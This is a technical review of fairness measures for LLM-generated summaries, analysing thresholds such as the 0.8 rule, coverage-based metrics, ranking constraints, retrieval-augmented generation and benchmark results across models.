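For some uses, such as product reviews, it may be enough for every group to appear somewhere in the summary. Zhang and colleagues recommend τ = 0 for this case. But with τ = 0, a summary is fair if every $q_k$ is at least zero. This is always true, so a summary that omits a group still passes.

A small positive threshold, such as 0.01, would catch a group whose share is exactly zero. This works with N-gramScore if none of the group's words occur in the summary, but ordinary words such as "the" make that unlikely. It doesn't work reliably with BERTScore and BARTScore, because softmax gives every group a positive share. A better way to check whether a group appears at all is to look for a statement in the summary that the group's posts support.

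### Second-Order Fairness with two groups

If there are only two groups and one falls short by $s$, the other has a surplus, so its shortfall is zero. The mean shortfall is $s/2$, and both shortfalls are $s/2$ away from it. SOF is therefore $s/2$, the same as UER, for every two-group summary.

The published results don't fit this. For Claritin, which has two groups, Zhang and colleagues report a UER of 7.53 and an SOF of 0.17. When they added a definition of fairness to the prompt, UER fell to 7.18 but SOF rose to 0.98. They also report a correlation of 0.43 between the two measures on this collection, though identical measures would have a correlation of 1. The reported SOF therefore can't be an average of the values the formula gives for individual summaries.

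The paper may have averaged each group's shortfall over the whole collection before applying the formula. In that case, a UER of 7.53 and an SOF of 0.17 mean that one gender fell short by 7.70 points on average and the other by 7.36. With the longer prompt, the figures would be 8.16 and 6.20. These figures would fit the paper's interpretation that the model treated men and women about equally at first and favored one gender after the change.

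Averaging first also gives the measure a clearer purpose. In a single summary, at least one group must have its full share, so the groups can't all fall short by the same positive amount, and SOF is zero only if the summary is perfectly proportional. Over many summaries, the shortfalls can even out between groups, so SOF can show whether the same group keeps falling short.

### Where the 0.8 comes from

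Zhang and colleagues say that the right threshold depends on the application, citing the paper on data summarization by Celis, Keswani and colleagues, although that paper uses exact quotas and no threshold. Zhang and colleagues use a threshold of 0.8 in all their experiments unless they state otherwise, and cite Dan Biddle's guide to employment testing for that value.

In US employment law, the 0.8 threshold is known as the *four-fifths rule*. The rule compares groups by *selection rate*, the fraction of a group's applicants whom an employer selects. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies generally treat a selection procedure as having an adverse impact if any race, sex or ethnic group has a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate.

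BUR makes a different comparison from the four-fifths rule, so the two can give different results. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for a job and the employer selects 20 women and 30 men. The selection rates are 20% and 30%, and their ratio of 0.67 fails the four-fifths rule. But women are 50% of the applicants and 40% of those selected, so their representation ratio is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8, which passes BUR.

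The two standards differ because a representation ratio divides a group's selection rate by the overall rate:

$$\frac{n_k/n}{N_k/N} = \frac{n_k/N_k}{n/N},$$

where $n_k$ of the $n$ people selected and $N_k$ of the $N$ applicants belong to group $k$. The overall rate here is 25%, and 20% is four fifths of that. The highest group's rate is never below the overall rate, so the four-fifths rule is always at least as strict as BUR with τ = 0.8.

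With two equally large groups, BUR would need a threshold of 0.89 to match the rule. The gap is much wider when the disadvantaged group is the larger one. If women are 90% of the applicants and 72% of those selected, their representation ratio is still 0.8, but men are selected at 3.5 times the women's rate. The "no adverse impact" rule that Dash and colleagues used for extractive summaries compares selection rates, so it is closer to the legal rule than BUR is.

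The law also lets an employer defend a practice whose result falls below four fifths by showing that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. A plaintiff can answer that a less harmful alternative would work equally well. Under BUR, a summary that falls below the threshold is unfair, whatever the reason.

### The legal status of the four-fifths rule

The rule belongs to the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. The US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the guidelines are unconstitutional in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (June 9, 2026). It objected that they allow employers to be held liable for unequal effects regardless of likely intent, and that this pressures employers to make decisions based on race.

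The opinion did not itself repeal the guidelines. In July, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) announced plans to rescind them, but existing rules stay in effect until it completes the process, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative Targeting Reporting Requirements, Selection Procedures* (2026). The proposed rescission has since gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The federal government's personnel office has already removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations, NT Lakis reports in *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*.

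Rescinding the guidelines would remove the official standard that gives the 0.8 threshold its authority, so a researcher who uses that number would need to justify it for the text in question. It would not affect BUR directly, since the guidelines never applied to summaries. Nor would it end liability for unequal effects, which Seyfarth notes is part of the Civil Rights Act itself.

### Readers may care about opinions more than authors

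All four measures assume that a fair summary gives each group the right amount of text. Shandilya, Dash and colleagues tested whether readers see fairness this way in *Fairness for Whom* (2020). They used FairSumm to make 15-tweet summaries with a known mix of groups. For example, each summary in one batch about an election had three neutral tweets, and the other twelve ranged from all pro-Democratic to all pro-Republican. In a second batch, each summary had five neutral tweets, and the other ten varied over the same range.

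Six people judged the summaries without knowing who had written the tweets. They could tell fair summaries from unfair ones, but their reasons depended on the topic. Some judgments matched the balance of groups, while others depended more on whether the summary covered the different opinions. With only six readers and two topics, the study can't show how common each view is, but it suggests that measuring a group's share of the text can miss what readers consider unfair.

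### Equal Coverage

Repetition in the source makes this problem worse. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization*, point out that reviews often repeat one another, and that a proportional summary may have to repeat itself too. They propose measuring how much of each group's input the summary covers, rather than each group's share of the summary.

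Their measure, **Equal Coverage**, takes four steps:

1. Use a language model to split the summary into simple sentences with one fact each.
2. For every source document and every sentence, use an *entailment model* to estimate the probability that the document supports the sentence.
3. Average these probabilities over all documents and sentences to get the overall coverage $C$, and over group $k$'s documents to get its coverage $C_k$.
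4. Average the differences between the groups' coverage and the overall coverage:

$$\mathrm{EC} = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{k=1}^{r} |C - C_k|.$$

Zero is the fairest value. Suppose a hotel has four positive reviews, which all praise the view, and two negative reviews, which both complain about noise. All the reviews are equally long, and so are the summary's sentences.

| Summary | Coverage of positive reviews | Coverage of negative reviews | Equal Coverage | Lowest representation ratio |
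|---|---|---|---|---|
| View, noise | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.75 |
| View, view again, noise | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 1.00 |

The short summary mentions everything the reviewers said, but it is unfair under BUR because only half of it is positive, compared with two thirds of the source. Repeating the praise makes the summary fair under BUR but worsens its Equal Coverage score. Li and colleagues add that a model can write "most guests" or "a few guests" to show how common an opinion is instead of repeating it.

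Under Equal Coverage, groups with varied opinions get more space. If one negative review complained about noise and the other about slow check-in, a summary with one sentence each on the view, the noise and the check-in would cover a third of each group's document-sentence pairs. Equal Coverage would be zero, although two thirds of the summary would be negative. This addresses the case Dash and colleagues raised, in which one group agrees and another is divided. However, readers might conclude that most guests disliked the hotel unless the wording makes clear that they didn't.

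Equal Coverage counts a summary as perfectly fair if no document supports anything in it, because all the coverage values are then zero. It therefore needs a separate check for accuracy. Its values are also hard to compare across collections. When Li and colleagues picked source sentences to maximize the measure, it reached 0.36 for one set of news articles but only 0.07 for one set of tweets.

### Coverage Parity

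A system's summaries may each be only slightly unbalanced but always in the same direction. Suppose that in every summary by system A, coverage is 0.1 above the overall level for negative reviews and 0.1 below it for positive ones. System B's summaries are equally unbalanced, but half favor negative reviews and half favor positive ones. Both systems have an average Equal Coverage of 0.1, even though only system A consistently favors one side.

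Li and colleagues detect this with **Coverage Parity**. For each document $i$, they take its coverage $c_i$ minus the overall coverage $C$ for its own set of documents. They then average these differences over all of a group's documents in the collection:

$$\mathrm{CP} = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{k=1}^{r} \left|\, \operatorname*{mean}_{i \in \text{group } k} (c_i - C) \,\right|.$$

The differences keep their signs until after they are averaged, so opposite imbalances cancel out. If the groups are equally large, Coverage Parity is 0.1 for system A and zero for system B. The signs also show which group a system favors.

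Because of the cancellation, a good score is little evidence that any one summary is balanced. A shopper who reads a single summary by system B still gets a slanted picture. Li and colleagues therefore recommend using both measures.

Coverage Parity also depends on the test data. On Amazon reviews, most models favored the majority sentiment in a document set, so a collection in which most sets were dominated by negative reviews would make a model look biased toward them. Li and colleagues avoid this by using equal numbers of document sets dominated by each group.

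The results of both measures also depend on the entailment model. Li and colleagues compared three such models and found that they usually ranked the summarizers similarly. But for Coverage Parity on a collection of political tweets, the rankings from two of the models were practically unrelated, with a correlation of −0.13. The researchers also had no suitable data for checking the entailment models' accuracy on tweets and reviews.

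### Which measures agree with people

Li and colleagues had three annotators rate each of 25 GPT-3.5 summaries of Amazon reviews as fair or as leaning to one side. Each summary covered eight short reviews, each clearly positive or clearly negative. The researchers chose only summaries on which Equal Coverage and the proportional measure, computed with BARTScore, disagreed. The annotators' judgments matched Equal Coverage in 17 cases and the proportional measure in 8.

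Li and colleagues report that this difference is statistically significant. The evidence is less clear under a simple coin-toss test, where a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 11% of the time. Because the cases were selected, 17 out of 25 is not an accuracy rate for ordinary summaries.

A more important limitation is that the annotators' instructions defined fairness in terms of coverage. Annotators had to list the distinct positive and negative opinions, work out what proportion of each the summary mentioned, and call the summary fair if the proportions were about equal. The test therefore shows that Equal Coverage matches this definition better than the proportional measure does, but it doesn't show that readers without instructions would prefer Equal Coverage.

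Li and colleagues compared Coverage Parity with Second-Order Fairness by drawing 5,000 random groups of summaries and checking which measure identified the side that the annotators considered overrepresented. Coverage Parity matched the annotators in 95% of the groups and Second-Order Fairness in 5%. All 5,000 groups reuse the same annotated summaries, so they provide no more independent evidence than the original 25 cases.

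## What a selection guarantee implies for a threshold measure

If a text consists of copied items, quotas and the Binary Unfair Rate (BUR) are closely related, because BUR amounts to a list of minimum counts. The papers on selection and on generated text don't work out this relation, so the derivations below are original, except where a source is named, and are based on the papers' definitions.

### A threshold as a set of minimum counts

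Suppose a summary consists of $n$ equally long posts, each by a member of exactly one group. If group $v$ wrote $c_v$ of them, its share of the summary is $c_v/n$. The summary passes BUR if, for every group, this share is at least τ times the group's share of the source, $p_v$. Multiplying by $n$, and rounding up because $c_v$ is a whole number, gives

$$c_v \;\ge\; \lceil \tau\, n\, p_v \rceil \quad \text{for every group } v.$$

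This lower bound is like those that Celis and colleagues place on rankings, except that it applies only to the whole set and not to shorter prefixes. A selection passes BUR if and only if it meets all of these counts.

For example, women wrote 62% of the Claritin tweets from which Dash and colleagues selected 50. With τ = 0.8, BUR requires at least 25 tweets by women (0.8 × 31 = 24.8) and 16 by men (0.8 × 19 = 15.2). If the tweets are equally long, any summary with 25 to 34 tweets by women passes, so an equal split just passes. The stricter "no adverse impact" rule allows only 29 to 33 tweets by women.

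For the election tweets, the minimums are 25 pro-Republican, 13 pro-Democratic and 3 neutral tweets. Equal representation falls short of the pro-Republican minimum because it gives each group 16 or 17 places, and 17 is only 55% of the pro-Republican group's proportional number.

Celis and colleagues offer exact proportional quotas as one setting of their summarization method. If each $n p_v$ is a whole number, these quotas give every group a ratio of 1 and so pass at every threshold up to 1. But a designer who only needs to pass BUR can set lower minimums. In the election example, these minimums fix 41 of the 50 places, and the system can fill the other nine by utility alone.

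Geyik and colleagues at LinkedIn define *MinSkew* as the lowest skew of any group, which is the logarithm of the lowest representation ratio. BUR depends on the same ratio, so a list passes BUR at τ = 0.8 exactly when its MinSkew is at least ln 0.8, or about −0.223.

### Rounding down fails small groups

The LinkedIn bounds guarantee a group its proportional number of places, rounded down. BUR multiplies the unrounded number by τ and rounds the result up, which is stricter for small groups and more lenient for large ones.

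| Proportional number of places | Guaranteed by rounding down | Needed for BUR at τ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 2.4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3.9 | 3 | 4 |
| 4.9 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 10 | 8 |
| 31 | 31 | 25 |

In the earlier example, three groups with target shares of 55%, 30% and 15% have five, three and one candidates in the top nine. The LinkedIn bounds allow position 10 to go to either the largest or the smallest group. The DetCons algorithm gives it to the largest, which leaves the smallest group with one place in ten and a ratio of 0.1/0.15 = 0.67, so the list fails BUR. If the position goes to the smallest group instead, the ratios are 0.91, 1 and 1.33, and the list passes with counts of five, three and two, the only counts that pass for ten places.

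If rounding down gives a group $m$ places, its ratio is above $m/(m+1)$, because its proportional number was below $m+1$. With $m = 4$ the ratio is above 0.8, so rounded-down bounds guarantee a pass at τ = 0.8 if every group's proportional number is at least four. A 15% group reaches this number at 27 items and a 10% group at 40. In the top 100 of a LinkedIn search that meets the bounds, both genders pass if each has at least 4% of the qualified candidates.

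The Unfair Error Rate (UER) is less sensitive to rounding. Rounding down takes less than one place from a group, so UER stays below $1/n$, or two percentage points in a set of 50 items.

The minimum counts from statistical tests are weaker guarantees. For a 30% group in a top ten, FA\*IR requires one member (a ratio of 0.33) and hyperFA\*IR, with its pool of 20, requires two (0.67). Both would fail BUR, which requires three and makes no allowance for chance.

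### When no selection can pass

Sometimes the required counts add up to more than $n$. If two groups each wrote half of the source, a summary of three posts needs $\lceil 1.2 \rceil = 2$ from each. A split of two to one gives the group with one post a ratio of 0.67, so every possible summary is unfair at τ = 0.8. With shares of 40%, 30% and 30% and a summary of five posts, each group needs two posts, for a total of six.

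Any positive threshold requires at least one item from every group, so a set can't pass if there are more groups than items. The debates that Zhang and colleagues use have up to ten speakers, and an extract of five sentences couldn't represent all ten.

Rounding up adds less than one item per group, so with $r$ groups the required counts add up to less than $\tau n + r$. They always fit if

$$n \;\ge\; \frac{r-1}{1-\tau}.$$

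At τ = 0.8, this means 5 items for two groups, 10 for three, 20 for five and 45 for ten. Shorter sets can pass for some source shares but not others. For instance, four items can represent two equal groups but not groups of 35% and 65%.

An evaluator who applies BUR to short extracts should therefore first compute the highest ratio that any selection could reach. In the example with five posts, even the best selections leave one 30% group with a single post and a ratio of 0.67. Every selection falls below a threshold of 0.8, so a verdict of "unfair" gives no information about the summarizer.

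### Upper bounds protect the other groups

Several of the ranking algorithms guarantee only upper bounds. An upper bound on one group reserves places for the others, so when the groups are disjoint and cover the pool, group $v$ gets at least

$$n - \sum_{w \ne v} U_w$$

places, where $U_w$ is the upper bound on group $w$. With three or more groups, rounding can remove this protection. Suppose three groups have 45%, 45% and 10% of the pool, and ten places are available. Each large group may take $\lceil 4.5 \rceil = 5$ places, which fills the list and leaves the small group with a ratio of zero.

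Looser caps have a simple translation when the groups are equally large. In their experiments, Mehrotra and Vishnoi limit each of $p$ groups to $\phi/p$ of the places, where $\phi = 1$ enforces equal representation. If all but one of the groups fill their caps, the remaining group has a ratio of

$$p - (p-1)\,\phi.$$

Ignoring rounding, BUR at τ = 0.8 therefore requires φ to be at most 1.2 for two groups and 1.07 for four. Mehrotra and Vishnoi give stricter limits for the 80% rule, 1.11 and 1.05, because it compares the worst-off group with the best-off one. A selection that caps each of two equal groups at 57.5% (φ = 1.15) would pass BUR but could break the 80% rule.

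The approximation algorithm of Celis and colleagues for overlapping groups can exceed its caps by a factor of two, so caps of one half on women and men don't guarantee either group a positive ratio. Halving the caps beforehand doesn't help if everyone in the pool is a woman or a man. Caps of 30%, for example, would keep each group to at most 60%, which would be enough for BUR if the groups are equally large, but they make 40% of the places impossible to fill, so the algorithm's abundance condition fails.

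### Uncertain labels need long lists

When group labels are uncertain, the permitted excess over a bound, relative to the bound, shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the list length $n$ grows. Suppose there are two groups of equal size and neither may get more than $\frac{n}{2}(1 + 1/\sqrt{n})$ places. Each group then gets at least $1 - 1/\sqrt{n}$ of its equal share, $\frac{n}{2}$, and this minimum ratio reaches 0.8 at 25 places.

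This calculation ignores the constants in the theorem. With the constants that Mehrotra and Vishnoi prove, and assuming two groups and a 10% chance of failure, the permitted excess falls to 20% only at about 2.4 million places. Their sharper version for proportional bounds would still need more than 300 places to reach 20% if its slack shrinks at the same rate.

Even without these constants, a list of 25 people fails BUR at τ = 0.8 with a probability of 23% if each person is equally likely to belong to either group. An operator with only weak evidence about people's groups therefore can't promise a low BUR for a first page of results.

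### Order and overrepresentation

In the earlier example, five candidates belong to group A and three to group B, and six of the eight get a place. Here are the three rankings under BUR and UER.

| | Sorted by score | Equal bounds | Proportional bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items from A and B | 5 and 1 | 3 and 3 | 4 and 2 |
| Representation ratio of A | 1.33 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Representation ratio of B | 0.44 | 1.33 | 0.89 |
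| BUR at τ = 0.8 | 1 (unfair) | 0 (fair) | 0 (fair) |
| UER (percentage points) | 10.4 | 6.3 | 2.1 |

The equal ranking passes because it gives A exactly the three places it needs. At any higher threshold, the ranking would count as unfair to the larger group.

BUR's result does not depend on the order of the items. The best ranking that only has to pass BUR puts four As first and two Bs last. It has the same ratios as the ranking with proportional bounds and a slightly higher DCG (2.94 versus 2.93), but a reader who stops after four positions sees nobody from B.

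Applying BUR to each prefix would catch this, but it would also reject the ranking with proportional bounds, whose order is A, A, B, A, A, B. Group B is missing from that ranking's top two and has a ratio of 0.67 in the top four and 0.53 in the top five. The equal ranking, which alternates between the groups, passes at every length from two upward. Because BUR rounds up, it requires more items from a small group near the top than proportional bounds do. No ranking passes at position 1, so an evaluator has to choose which prefix lengths to test.

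BUR also has no direct limit on how much a group may gain. If every other group keeps at least τ times its share, a group with share $p$ can reach

$$1 - \tau(1-p).$$

At τ = 0.8, a 10% group can take up to 28% of the summary, and a 2% group can take 21.6%, almost eleven times its share. A summary could therefore make a fringe opinion look like the view of a substantial minority and still count as fair. The upper bounds in the ranking constraints prevent this directly and would, for example, limit a 10% group to ten of 100 places.

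UER rises when a group is overrepresented, because its surplus leaves the other groups with a shortfall. In any summary that passes BUR at τ = 0.8, the shortfalls add up to less than 20% of the text. UER is therefore below 10 points with two groups and below 4 with five.

### From counting items to counting words

BUR and minimum counts are equivalent only when the selected texts are equally long. Zhang and colleagues note that tweets vary in length, so even their artificial summaries with the same gender mix as the source are not strictly fair.

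The effect has a simple form when the counts are exactly proportional. Let $s_v$ be the average length of the selected items from group $v$, divided by the average length of all that group's items. Then

$$\frac{q_v}{p_v} = \frac{s_v}{\sum_w p_w s_w},$$

where $q_v$ and $p_v$ are shares of words. A group that always writes short posts is not at a disadvantage, since its share of the source is small for the same reason. The ratio falls only if the system picks unusually short posts from one group or unusually long ones from another. Suppose women and men wrote equal numbers of posts, averaging 20 words. A summary with two posts of 15 words by women and two of 25 words by men has perfect quotas, but women have 37.5% of the words and a ratio of 0.75.

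A designer could put the bounds on words instead. The exact ranking algorithms would then not apply as they stand, because they rely on every item adding one to its group's count.

The equivalence fails when text fits several groups, even if all items are equally long. N-gramScore counts a word for every group that used it. Suppose a summary consists only of men's tweets, and a fraction $s$ of its words also occur in women's tweets. The measured share of women is then $s/(1+s)$. If women wrote half of the source, their measured share must be at least 40% to pass BUR, so this summary passes when two thirds of its words also occur in women's tweets.

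The opposite error, in which a proportional extract seems unfair to the larger group, doesn't require every word to be shared. Suppose women wrote 80% of the source and 80% of the selected text, and a fraction $s$ of the words occur in both groups' tweets, whoever wrote them. Women's measured share is

$$\frac{s + 0.8\,(1-s)}{1+s}.$$

This falls below the required 64% once more than about 36% of the words are shared. With 60% shared words, a perfectly proportional extract gives women a ratio of 0.72 and counts as unfair to them. A quota and BUR can therefore give different results even when both work as intended.

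Human annotation also requires a choice about how to credit facts that both groups support. In a sample annotation from Zhang and colleagues, five facts are supported only by the first group's tweets and three by both groups' tweets. Splitting the shared facts equally gives totals of 6.5 and 1.5, so the second group has 19% of the summary. Crediting each shared fact fully to both groups, as N-gramScore does with words, gives totals of 8 and 3, so the second group has 27%. If that group had written 30% of the source, the summary would fail BUR under the first rule and pass under the second.

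### A measure between rankings and texts

Some measures count words but apply to ranked lists of existing documents. *Measuring Bias in a Ranked List using Term-based Representations* (Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2024) proposes one called TExFAIR. It gives each group a list of terms, such as "she" and "daughter" for women or "he" and "son" for men, instead of assigning documents to groups. A group's representation depends on how much attention its terms receive.

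A document at position $j$ contributes to a group's exposure the fraction of its words that are on the group's list, multiplied by the DCG discount for that position. A group's share is the sum of its contributions divided by the total for all groups. For example, if the first of two 100-word passages contains four male terms and the second contains four female terms, male terms have 61% of the exposure and female terms 39%, because the first passage gets more attention.

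TExFAIR compares these shares with a target, which is one half for each gender. It then reduces the measured bias if many documents contain no gender terms. With two groups and equal targets, the published formula simplifies to

$$\mathrm{TExFAIR} = 1 - \rho\,(1 - r),$$

where $r$ is the lower of the two representation ratios and ρ is the position-weighted fraction of documents that contain at least one group term. If every document contains such a term, ρ is 1 and TExFAIR is simply the lowest representation ratio. A threshold of 0.8 on TExFAIR would then match BUR with equal targets.

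A smaller ρ makes the same threshold more lenient. When only a quarter of the weighted documents mention gender, a list can have 90% male terms and 10% female terms and still score 0.8. This is reasonable if the goal is to judge the page as a whole, but a score can't be converted into a group's share without knowing ρ. A score of 0.75 corresponds to a share of 37.5% for the less represented gender if ρ is 1, and 25% if ρ is one half.

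A quota on the whole list doesn't guarantee a high TExFAIR score. Suppose a list has five documents about women and five about men, each containing terms for only that gender, at the same density. If the five about women come last, women get 35% of the exposure and a ratio of 0.70. Equal lower bounds on every prefix require a document about women by position 2, another by position 4, and so on. In the worst case these bounds allow, women get 45% of the exposure and a ratio of 0.89. The prefix bounds therefore also limit how low a position-weighted measure can fall, as long as the density of terms is similar. If the documents about men use three times as many gender terms, the ratio can fall far below 0.8 even with the bounds in place.

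TExFAIR also differs from measures such as the older NFaiRR, which rates the neutrality of each document separately and then averages over the list. Under NFaiRR, a list that alternates between one-sided documents about women and men scores zero, the same as a list entirely about men. TExFAIR rates the alternating list as fairer because it balances the two groups. Abolghasemi and colleagues found only moderate correlations between the two measures across 11 ranking systems, from 0.34 to 0.55.

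Like BUR, the score describes an output and not the cause of its bias. Abolghasemi and colleagues swapped the gendered words in the whole collection and checked how much the rankings of four systems changed. The rankings from BM25, a traditional word-matching ranker, changed least, although its lists were the least balanced.

### Two fair stages can be unfair together

Many systems first retrieve documents and then have a language model write an answer from them, a method called *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG). A group constraint can control the retrieved set, but the reader sees only the answer. If a group has share $p$ of the source, $s$ of the retrieved documents and $q$ of the answer, then

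$$\frac{q}{p} = \frac{s}{p}\cdot\frac{q}{s}.$$

If retrieval keeps the first ratio above $\tau_1$ and generation keeps the second above $\tau_2$, the overall ratio is only guaranteed to be above $\tau_1\tau_2$. Two stages with thresholds of 0.8 therefore guarantee 0.64. For example, work by women might make up 50% of the source, 40% of the retrieved documents and 32% of the answer. If both stages use the same threshold, it must be about 0.89 to guarantee 0.8 overall. If retrieval is exactly proportional, the overall ratio equals the generation ratio.

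The product is a worst case because generation may also correct an imbalance in retrieval. The rule assumes that the model writes only from the retrieved documents. If retrieval omits a group, $q/s$ has no meaning, and the group can appear in the answer only through the model's training data.

Bower, Strauss and colleagues (2017), in *Fair Pipelines*, reach a similar conclusion about hiring, where employers first decide whom to interview and then whom to hire. They use a different definition of fairness, based on equal opportunity, and show that combining fair stages may not produce a fair pipeline. They also identify circumstances in which it does.

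Experiments with RAG confirm that generation adds its own imbalance. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, asked models to choose between two equally suitable answers, one from each group. They measured bias on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means that the model chose both groups equally often. The bias of the answers, $R$, was approximately

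$$R = \sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j E_j + L,$$

where $E_j$ is the average bias of the documents in position $j$, $w_j$ is the model's sensitivity to that position, and $L$ is the model's own bias. This formula predicted the results of untested configurations in 17 of 24 settings.

If the model always chooses an answer, the less favored group has a representation ratio of $1 - |R|$ relative to an equal split. A threshold of 0.8 therefore requires $|R|$ to be at most 0.2. Perfectly balanced retrieval makes every $E_j$ zero, but the answers still have the model's own bias. If $L$ is 0.25, the ratio is 0.75 and no retrieval quota based on equal shares can raise it.

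The order of the documents also matters. Suppose every question comes with two documents, the first favoring women and the second favoring men. If the sensitivities are 0.5 and 0.2 and the model has no bias of its own, $R$ is 0.3 and men's ratio is 0.7, although equal numbers of documents favor women and men. Reversing the order for half of the questions would make both position averages zero and remove this bias. Zhao and colleagues find that the weights differ between models and that some are negative, so a designer would have to estimate them for each model.

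These results concern averages over many questions. A system can reach $R = 0$ by choosing women for one half of the questions and men for the other, even if the halves cover different subjects. Park, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found this kind of cancellation across nine topics. The difference between the rates at which the system chose men and women averaged close to zero, but its average size within a topic was 1.75 percentage points.

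An advantage in retrieval does not necessarily carry over to the generated answers. On eight of the nine topics, the system was more likely to retrieve the woman's Wikipedia article than the man's among its top five documents, yet on four topics its answers chose men more often. The disparities were small.

*Towards FairRAG* (Tikoo, 2026), a small study of one model, GPT-4o mini, reports an imbalance in the other direction. Tikoo used a collection with equal numbers of biographies of women and men and asked the model to name influential people in various fields. One method adjusted the ranking until women had 52% of the position-weighted exposure, but women made up 63% of the people the model cited. Men's ratio was therefore about 0.95 after retrieval and 0.74 in the answers, which is below 0.8.

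Another method aimed for roughly equal numbers of women and men among five retrieved biographies, but women received only 29% of the exposure. With DCG discounts, two women in the last two of five positions would receive 28%. Their ratio would be exactly 0.8 by count but 0.55 by exposure. In the answers, women made up 35% of the people cited, a ratio of 0.70. These figures are averages over 80 trials, so they don't show how many individual answers would fail BUR.

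## How representative generated summaries are, and what changes it

In 2023, most summaries by large language models failed the 0.8 threshold on five of the six collections in the first benchmark. Later studies use other measures and newer models, and reach different conclusions about whether larger models are fairer. Several methods can make summaries more balanced, but only a method that counts labeled items can guarantee a group's share.

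### The 2023 benchmark

Zhang and colleagues used BUR to compare nine models. Eight of them summarized all six collections, with the court and debate transcripts cut into segments. The table shows the percentage of unfair summaries for six of these models at τ = 0.8, averaged over the three attribution methods. (7B means 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model.)

| Model | Claritin | Election | Yelp | Amazon | Supreme Court | Debates |
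|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 63 | 79 | 42 | 76 | 97 | 84 |
| Llama 2 13B | 63 | 79 | 36 | 74 | 95 | 86 |
| Llama 2 70B | 62 | 80 | 37 | 75 | 97 | 86 |
| PaLM 2 | 68 | 87 | 46 | 84 | 98 | 89 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64 | 81 | 39 | 76 | 97 | 85 |
| GPT-4 | 66 | 80 | 39 | 75 | 97 | 88 |

How representative a summary is depends far more on the collection than on the model. GPT-4's summaries were about as unfair as GPT-3.5 Turbo's, and going from the smallest Llama 2 model to the largest changed no figure by more than five points.

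The very high rates for transcripts may partly come from the attribution methods' bias toward equal shares. If a method gives ten speakers equal shares, anyone who spoke more than 12.5% of the words counts as underrepresented. The ninth model, Claude Instant, could read whole transcripts at once. By N-gramScore, 99% of its court summaries and all of its debate summaries were unfair, but the average shortfall was only about two percentage points per speaker.

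Summaries written by people were often worse. Zhang and colleagues compared human-written summaries of reviews with GPT-3.5 Turbo's.

| Unfair summaries | N-gramScore | BERTScore | BARTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, human | 68% | 53% | 56% |
| Yelp, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 21% | 36% | 64% |
| Amazon, human | 95% | 95% | 92% |
| Amazon, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 68% | 77% | 93% |

By BARTScore, the only method checked against annotators, people did slightly better than the model. The human figures for Amazon also look suspicious and may be an error in the paper's table. N-gramScore and BERTScore both put the UER at 18.5 points, and the maximum for five groups is 20, so almost all of the text would have to represent the wrong groups.

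### Coverage in thirteen models

Li and colleagues tested thirteen models from six families on product reviews, two collections of tweets and two of news articles, with 300 sets of documents from each. Gemma 2 27B was the fairest overall by Equal Coverage, which compares how much of each group's input a summary covers. Llama 2 70B was the fairest by Coverage Parity, which measures whether a model consistently favors the same groups across many summaries. The paper's abstract instead names Claude 3 Sonnet as the fairest, probably because it was near the top on both measures and has the best combined score.

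The overall scores magnify small differences because they rescale each collection's results to a range of 0 to 1. On the Amazon reviews, Equal Coverage ranged only from 0.068 for the fairest model to 0.088 for the least fair. An older summarizer, COOP, scored 0.146.

The direction of the imbalance was more consistent than its size. All thirteen models overrepresented negative product reviews, so shoppers should expect summaries to give complaints slightly too much weight. All thirteen also overrepresented left-leaning tweets, but ten of them favored right-leaning sources most when summarizing news articles. A model's own political leaning can't easily explain both results.

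On each measure, the larger model was fairer than the smaller one in five of the six families, although sometimes by a tiny margin. The exceptions were Llama 3.1 for Equal Coverage and the GPT models for Coverage Parity.

### Pruned and mid-sized models

*Pruning* shrinks a trained model by removing some of its parameters. In *Less Is More?*, Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) pruned TinyLlama 1.1B, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B by up to 40%. They used BUR, UER and two other measures to compare the fairness of the models' summaries of political tweets and product reviews. Fairness generally fell as they removed more parameters, even when summary quality held up. The pruning method affected fairness more than the sample texts used to guide the pruning.

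Huang and colleagues also propose HGLA, which removes parameters that respond weakly to the input but strongly affect the output. Its results vary a lot. When right-leaning tweets guided the pruning of Llama 3, BUR worsened by 11 points after 10% pruning and improved by 10 points after 40%. Human judges compared 100 pairs of TinyLlama summaries, and Huang and colleagues converted the verdicts into Elo ratings, as used in chess. HGLA ranked first, but its 30-point lead over the next method corresponds to winning only about 54% of direct comparisons.

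A pruned model is not the same as a small model trained from the start. Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, compared sizes directly, using 13 models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. Each model summarized sets of news articles about the same event, with left-wing, centrist and right-wing outlets in every set. The five measures were:

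- the share of sentences with a neutral tone
- the gap between the most and least represented political leanings
- the distance between the political mix of the summary and that of the sources
- the share of named people, places and organizations that the summary kept
- how closely the summary's tone toward the most prominent names matched the sources

No model family was best on everything, but the mid-sized models Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B did best overall. The models tended to underrepresent centrist views.

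The case for mid-sized models rests partly on which model covers the largest area in a radar chart, and that area depends on the order of the axes. A model with two perfect scores and three scores of 0.2 covers 76% more area if the perfect scores are next to each other than if they are apart. The measure of political mix is also questionable, because it treats a classifier's confidence as a share. If the classifier is 90% sure that a summary is left-leaning, the summary counts as 90% left-leaning.

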